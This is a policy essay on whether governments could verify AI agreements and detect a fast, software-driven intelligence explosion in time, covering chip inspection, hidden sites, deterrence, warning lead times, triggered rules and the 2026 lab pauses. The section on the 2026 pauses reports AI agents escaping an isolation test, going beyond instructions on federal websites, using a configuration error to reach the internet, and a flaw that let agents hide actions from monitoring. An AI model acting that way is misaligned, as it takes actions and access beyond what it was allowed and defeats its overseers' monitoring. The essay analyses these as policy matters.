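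Inspection on this scale could also let governments see much more than research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that if most of the economy comes to depend on AI, monitoring nearly all AI use means monitoring nearly everything. The plan reserves some computing for consumers and bars anyone from storing their conversations, but the critic sees little to stop governments from dropping that protection. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing were private. He also argued that the alternatives would give the public even less insight into how companies and governments use AI.

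### Chips held in reserve

Plan A holds back algorithmic progress but lets the stock of chips grow. Davidson thinks this could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the chips to flammable buildings a city puts up while holding off a fire.

Total computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which makes it 25 times as fast by 2033 and about 600 times as fast by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and as little as a day if it broke down in 2040.

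These chips would be in declared, inspected buildings, and a government that broke the agreement could redirect them to AI research without building anything. It could also adopt the banned algorithms right away, since companies would have published them. Inspectors might therefore know where every chip is and still have only days to respond to a change in their use.

The speeds are probably exaggerated. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips a project has. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, that result can't inform the next attempt any sooner. Making a year of progress in a day would require finding a way around nearly every such delay on the first try.

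Davidson's concern remains serious even if the explosion takes months. If a shortage of chips for experiments would have prevented a software explosion in 2030, a 100-fold increase in chips could remove the shortage and allow the explosion to happen. How much research depends on chips for experiments is disputed, but the more it does, the better an agreement to limit chips would work, and the more dangerous it would be to accumulate them.

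He leans toward the reverse of Plan A, in which governments stop building chip plants and data centers and let AI improve slowly through software. If this went badly, they could still decide to add hardware. But after a decade of building, they would find it very hard to destroy data centers that their economies depended on. Kokotajlo counts a version of Plan A that relies on limiting computing among about five plans that could compete with his own.

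But Davidson identifies a major drawback, which is that better software is much more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects. An agreement that allows software progress would leave fewer idle chips available to a government that breaks it, but it would also make every hidden chip more useful.

### A shrinking target

Suppose that developing a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developing the same capability will take 10,000 after about 2.1 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, the same reduction will take about 1.3 years. (The time for a tenfold reduction is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain.) Both rates fall within the two- to sixfold range from earlier studies of algorithmic efficiency.

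The table follows the calculation down to smaller sites, with Koopmanschap and Barten's view of how easily outsiders could find each one.

| H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power | Years from now, at threefold a year | Years from now, at sixfold a year | If nobody disguises the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 0 | 0 | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.1 | 1.3 | Mostly detectable |
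| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4.2 | 2.6 | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 6.3 | 3.9 | No distinctive outward sign |

Inspectors who start by looking for 100-megawatt sites under an agreement could therefore be looking for 10-megawatt sites within one or two presidential visits. Between two and five years in, they would be looking for sites that satellite analysts will probably miss. Deliberately hidden sites could be missed earlier, since Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule them out even at the sizes in the first two rows.

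The legal limit would have to fall as well. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a maximum amount of computation for training a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would then take about eight years to reach the highest limit, which is too slow to matter much. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit has to drop to 10²⁶ after 2.1 years to cover models of the same capability, and the site could reach that in under ten months. After another 2.1 years, the limit would have to be 10²⁵, which the site could reach in about a month.

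A takeoff would shorten these times further. Chan and colleagues calculate a case in which software progress speeds up after full automation. The first tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 11 months, and the second takes less than five. The hardware needed for a fixed capability would therefore fall from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000 in about 16 months, possibly before negotiators had agreed on the first limits.

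Better chips also reduce the power needed. If computing per watt keeps improving by about 40% a year, as it has at the largest sites, and software adds a threefold gain each year, the power required would fall tenfold in about 1.6 years, instead of 2.1 with software alone. But a covert project would benefit only if it could get the new chips, which chip tracking is meant to prevent.

Algorithms are harder to keep from a covert project, though it may not get all of them. If a takeoff happens inside one secretive company, the improvements stay there unless somebody steals or discloses them. Not every improvement works with little hardware, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1.5-fold yearly gain at small scales, and at that rate a tenfold reduction in required compute takes 5.7 years. Davidson suggests an agreement could favor algorithms that work only with very large numbers of chips,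 so that covert projects would gain little from them.

Chip wear could also weaken a covert project, but better software could far outweigh the loss. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion believed that most chips fail after about five years of use. A project that lost four-fifths of its chips in that time and couldn't replace them could still do almost 50 times as much as when it started if its algorithms improved threefold a year.

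A drop in the number of chips needed for a given capability affects the three inspection tasks differently. Cameras and sensors at a declared site work just as well, because they monitor each chip. Inspectors can also still track new chips, although each missing chip matters more. Finding hidden sites fails first, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Alexander concludes that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, governments that don't trust one another can no longer make a reliable deal, because any of them could be hiding a few such machines.

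The two paths to takeoff are connected because software progress steadily makes satellites less useful for detecting hardware violations. Verification works best before a software takeoff begins, and an agreement that limits chips but not algorithms will become harder to enforce every year.

### Deterrence without a clear signal

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a negotiated agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another from racing to dominate AI. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centers. The proposal assumes that rivals can see each other's progress well enough to know when to act.

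Plan A combines inspection with a threat of its own. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the United States and China could destroy each other's. The chips in them would stop working without regular coded messages from the rival government. If either government caught the other breaking the agreement, it could disable the other's AI.

The critic of *AI 2040* compared this threat with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other knows this, but the start of an AI takeoff has no equivalent signal. He asked readers to imagine learning of a nuclear launch only from a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who had concluded that somebody might have launched. He was objecting to Plan A, but the objection applies more strongly to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, because a state that relied on spies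 and satellites would know less than one with inspectors inside the data centers.

If violations are rare, even a fairly good monitoring system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that a rival has started a forbidden takeoff, and the system raises an alarm in 90% of such cases but also in 5% of years when nothing is wrong. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has started a takeoff is only about 15%. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise it to about 77%. A government might act on that, but it isn't obvious where a second sign would come from in a software takeoff inside declared buildings.

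Davidson also notes that fear of retaliation, which deters governments from launching a nuclear attack, would under Plan A deter them from punishing a violation. The violator would respond by destroying the punishing government's data centers. That loss would be immediate and certain, while the danger from the violation would be debatable. As a possible fix, he suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threatened punishment without human approval. Given the false alarms in the example above, this would require far better evidence than any monitoring method now provides.

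The critic also complained that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. A co-author of the plan replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that countries able to see each other's research and disable each other's computing would still be better off than they are now, even if they had to settle each dispute as it came. The point about transparency is the more persuasive part of his reply, because a rival's researchers who could read the code and see the experiments might recognize a takeoff early enough for their government to object before it had to consider an attack. They would not have that chance if their government relied on a threat based on satellite images of the same data centers.

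## How much time each path leaves governments to respond

A government gets less time from a warning sign than the lead time suggests, because somebody has to interpret the sign and officials then have to act on it. What remains is the usable time:

usable time = lead time − delay in reading the sign − time needed to act

If the result is negative, the response comes too late by that amount. The argument's fifth premise is that policies tied to construction would miss a software-driven takeoff or act on it late. If so, a government that watches only buildings would have no usable time to respond to such a takeoff.

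### From breaking ground to enforcing a law

TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about 42 months later. The first building at Stargate Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation.

Laws vary even more in how long they take. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The original draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Duties for the developers of those models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. California's effort took 23 months. A state senator introduced a bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. The same senator introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect on January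 1, 2026.

The only timelines available for a software loop come from models. In the case that Chan and colleagues calculate, the pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation and reaches ten times the starting pace seven and a half months after that.

The table sets the deadline for action at the tenfold point or, for buildings, at the start of operation. Both deadlines are only conventions, since nobody knows the real point of no return. The table also assumes that outsiders need three months to read each sign. It then compares a new law that takes 12 months, like SB 53, with an existing one that officials can apply within a month.

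| Sign | Lead time | Left after reading the sign | Usable time with a new law | Usable time with a prepared measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins on a chip plant | 42 months | 39 months | 27 months | 38 months |
| Builders clear land for a data center | 16 months | 13 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| A company reports that AI does all its research | 17 months | 14 months | 2 months | 13 months |
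| Released models improve at twice the old pace | 7.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months too late | 3.5 months |

A law that took as long as the EU AI Act would come too late in every row of the table. Reports from inside the company give more than twice the lead time of released models, because the acceleration doesn't show up in products until it is well under way. If the company also held its models back for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, outsiders relying on products would recognize the change only after the tenfold point.

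The figures for buildings are too favorable because three months is enough to notice a data center, but not to tell whether it is part of a takeoff or an ordinary boom. If telling them apart took a year, only four months would remain before the data center opened, and a law that took 12 months would come eight months too late.

The fifth premise therefore holds if software progress can accelerate on existing chips. If it accelerates and then stalls for lack of chips, a policy triggered by construction would miss the first jump but could still respond to the hardware growth that followed. The premise is weakest if experiments need more and more chips from the start.

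### Between one report and the next

Reports from companies help only if they come often enough. If progress becomes ten times faster, two and a half years of progress at the old pace will happen between quarterly reports. A regulator would need a report every nine days to limit the progress between reports to what used to happen in a quarter.

The interval also matters while the pace is still rising. Suppose a company in Chan and colleagues' case reports its pace every quarter, starting two months after full automation. Relative to the pace at the start, the reports would read:

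| Months after full automation | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 9.5 |

If the law set a trigger at twice the old pace, the report in month 11 would set it off, with six months left before the tenfold point. A trigger at five times the old pace sounds only moderately less cautious, but no report would show it until month 17. (The equation behind these figures eventually gives infinite progress, which Chan and colleagues say real constraints make impossible, so it can't describe what happens much later.)

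A government could shorten the delay by requiring a report within days of any large change in pace, rather than waiting for the next scheduled one. Officials would still need time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, describes a hypothetical twentieth century that happens ten times faster, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

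Technology would speed up in such a period, but people would not think or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to technology advancing at its normal speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help a good deal, but officials would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

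### When construction speeds up too

Physical buildout leaves governments the most time to respond at today's building speeds, but AI and robots could make building faster. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades. At that rate, output would grow about 38-fold in the 63 months that the EU AI Act took from proposal to enforcement.

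Faster building would also shorten the lead time at each site. If builders finished a chip plant in 12 months instead of 42, a new law like SB 53 would take effect three months after the plant was finished instead of 27 months before.

The expansion would probably begin slowly. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output can't rise much above current trends until new factories open. Production has been doubling about every three years, averaged across all kinds of robots. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Outsiders could watch for new robot factories and a surge in orders for reducers, since both would have to come before a large increase in robot output.

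An industrial explosion could therefore be visible from the beginning but still become too fast for ordinary lawmaking. Governments would have the most time at the start, when the new factories would also be hardest to distinguish from normal investment. The yearly doubling is an estimate for an economy that has already automated physical work, so it is little help in predicting how long this early period would last.

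### What prompted the pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI halted development of its models twice within three months after incidents involving its own agents, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first halt followed the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test meant to keep them isolated.

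Accounts differ on what caused the second halt. Condon linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and reposted it elsewhere online. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's own dates fit the second account better. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training on October 1. The pause therefore began on September 20, five days before OpenAI told the public about the incidents on federal websites.

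During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own systems, and used them to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organizations had not verified this.

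The public learned on October 23 that training had resumed 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A government relying on public statements would have spent most of October believing that OpenAI's most advanced training was still paused.

In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. A photo caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the statement to OpenAI's security incident, which the statement doesn't mention.

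No published metric had crossed an agreed limit, so the signatories were acting on a forecast. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Yudkowsky said a fire alarm also establishes common knowledge. In this case, the alarm was many people with inside knowledge speaking at once, and outsiders could see this without access to any company's data.

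In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave both kinds of reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

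On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". The company had raised its alignment and security standards and decided that it did not yet meet them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees into safety-related work, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

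*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the skeptical software blog Tech Trenches, questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay took place, since nobody outside saw the original date and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The post still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors who read the prospectus's risk factors closely could have known about the delay five weeks before it made headlines.

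OpenAI reacted to incidents, the employees wrote their letter because they expected automation, and Anthropic acted on its own assessment of its safeguards. None of these decisions was a response to construction. Incidents produced the quickest response, which is a reason for governments to require prompt reports of them. But incidents are an unreliable warning of takeoff, because badly supervised agents can cause one while research moves at its usual pace, and a software loop could accelerate for months without causing any.

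### Waiting for clearer evidence

Governments could wait until the signs of takeoff are clear. The best argument for waiting is that early restrictions may provide time that nobody can use. Amodei thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense for this reason. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, but a skeptic could use the same reasoning to argue for waiting until the next generation.

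An explosion may also not be close. AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger one, and Chan and colleagues say a shortage of data could hold back progress. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems that surpass them. AI systems can generate their own training data where they can quickly check the results, as in mathematics and coding. In fields such as biology, checking results may require slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

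Outside measurements also give some support for waiting. Amodei says progress became drastically faster over the summer, but in September the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were still following their earlier trend. He may have seen improvements in unreleased models, or he may be overestimating how much faster research has become. A few more months of data would help show which is true.

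The main risk of waiting is that the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act on it. In the table above, a government that started writing a law after released models had begun to improve visibly faster would be seven and a half months late. Waiting is reasonable if a takeoff would be gradual, but the government would have to be fairly confident of that in advance.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, suggests a compromise in which companies keep building and developing freely but, as with new drugs, need approval before they release a model. The comparison to drugs doesn't hold for a software loop, because a company can use an unreleased model to start improving its successor right away, whereas an unapproved drug can't help invent the next one.

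### Rules that wait for a trigger

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A government could pass the law now, but most of its restrictions would apply only after a stated event. Chan and colleagues suggest options that include:

- a limit on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period;
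- procedures, worked out with data center operators, for pausing particular research workloads;
- isolated computer networks for certain evaluations and uses of automated researchers;
- emergency plans and war games for a rapid takeoff.

At its best, this approach requires little while nothing unusual is happening and reduces the time needed to act from a year or more to weeks. Some preparation has begun. In October the White House put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, and according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, his job includes developing plans for responding to threats from superintelligence. But plans don't give officials the legal power to carry them out.

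The trigger has to be something that changes early in a software takeoff, so construction alone is not enough. Amodei proposes a trigger that doesn't require estimating the pace of research. Anthropic has started an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

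In Chan and colleagues' case, software efficiency doubles nine times in about 17 months. If each doubling required a new frontier model and capability research stopped during every wait, 14-day waits would extend those 17 months to roughly 21, and 60-day waits would extend them to nearly three years. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model could continue the research and some improvements don't need a new model. The company would also have to separate safety research from capability research, though the same experiment can serve both.

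Any trigger based on uncertain measurements can produce false alarms. Suppose each quarterly measurement has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing an acceleration. Over five years, or 20 measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about 5%, but the second measurement would take another three months, half the time left after the month-11 report in the earlier example. A law could reduce the damage by sending in inspectors after the first alarm and restricting research only after the second.

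A government could also abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except one it favors. The risk is greater if the evidence is confidential, since the public can't check whether the trigger was met. Legislators could require the restrictions to apply equally to all companies above the same level of capability. They could also have the restrictions expire after a fixed period unless they vote to renew them. These protections are easier to write before anyone has declared an emergency.

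### Restricting AI research now

A government that restricts research immediately doesn't have to detect a takeoff in time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

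Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, while the American lead over China is far shorter. On that view, a six-week delay at one company is much too short, and even a domestic slowdown of a year or two wouldn't be enough.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are great. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could bring forward many cures, a pause would lead to deaths that those cures could have prevented, even if it also reduced the risk of catastrophe. If no takeoff was near, the delay would bring little gain in safety. A lasting pause would also give governments broad powers over research throughout, while a triggered measure might never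 come into force.

OpenAI said that its short pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company now wants common standards, so that companies that take longer to secure their systems don't fall behind. It also proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems pass each successive threshold. This proposal is closer to rules with triggers than to Lifland's immediate pause.

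American politics may determine how soon any of this could happen. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so if they all supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at today's level of concern, but he sees signs of large enough majorities to override a veto on protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms. Those measures would reduce the time needed to interpret a warning sign and act on it, even if Congress could not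 yet agree on when to use them.
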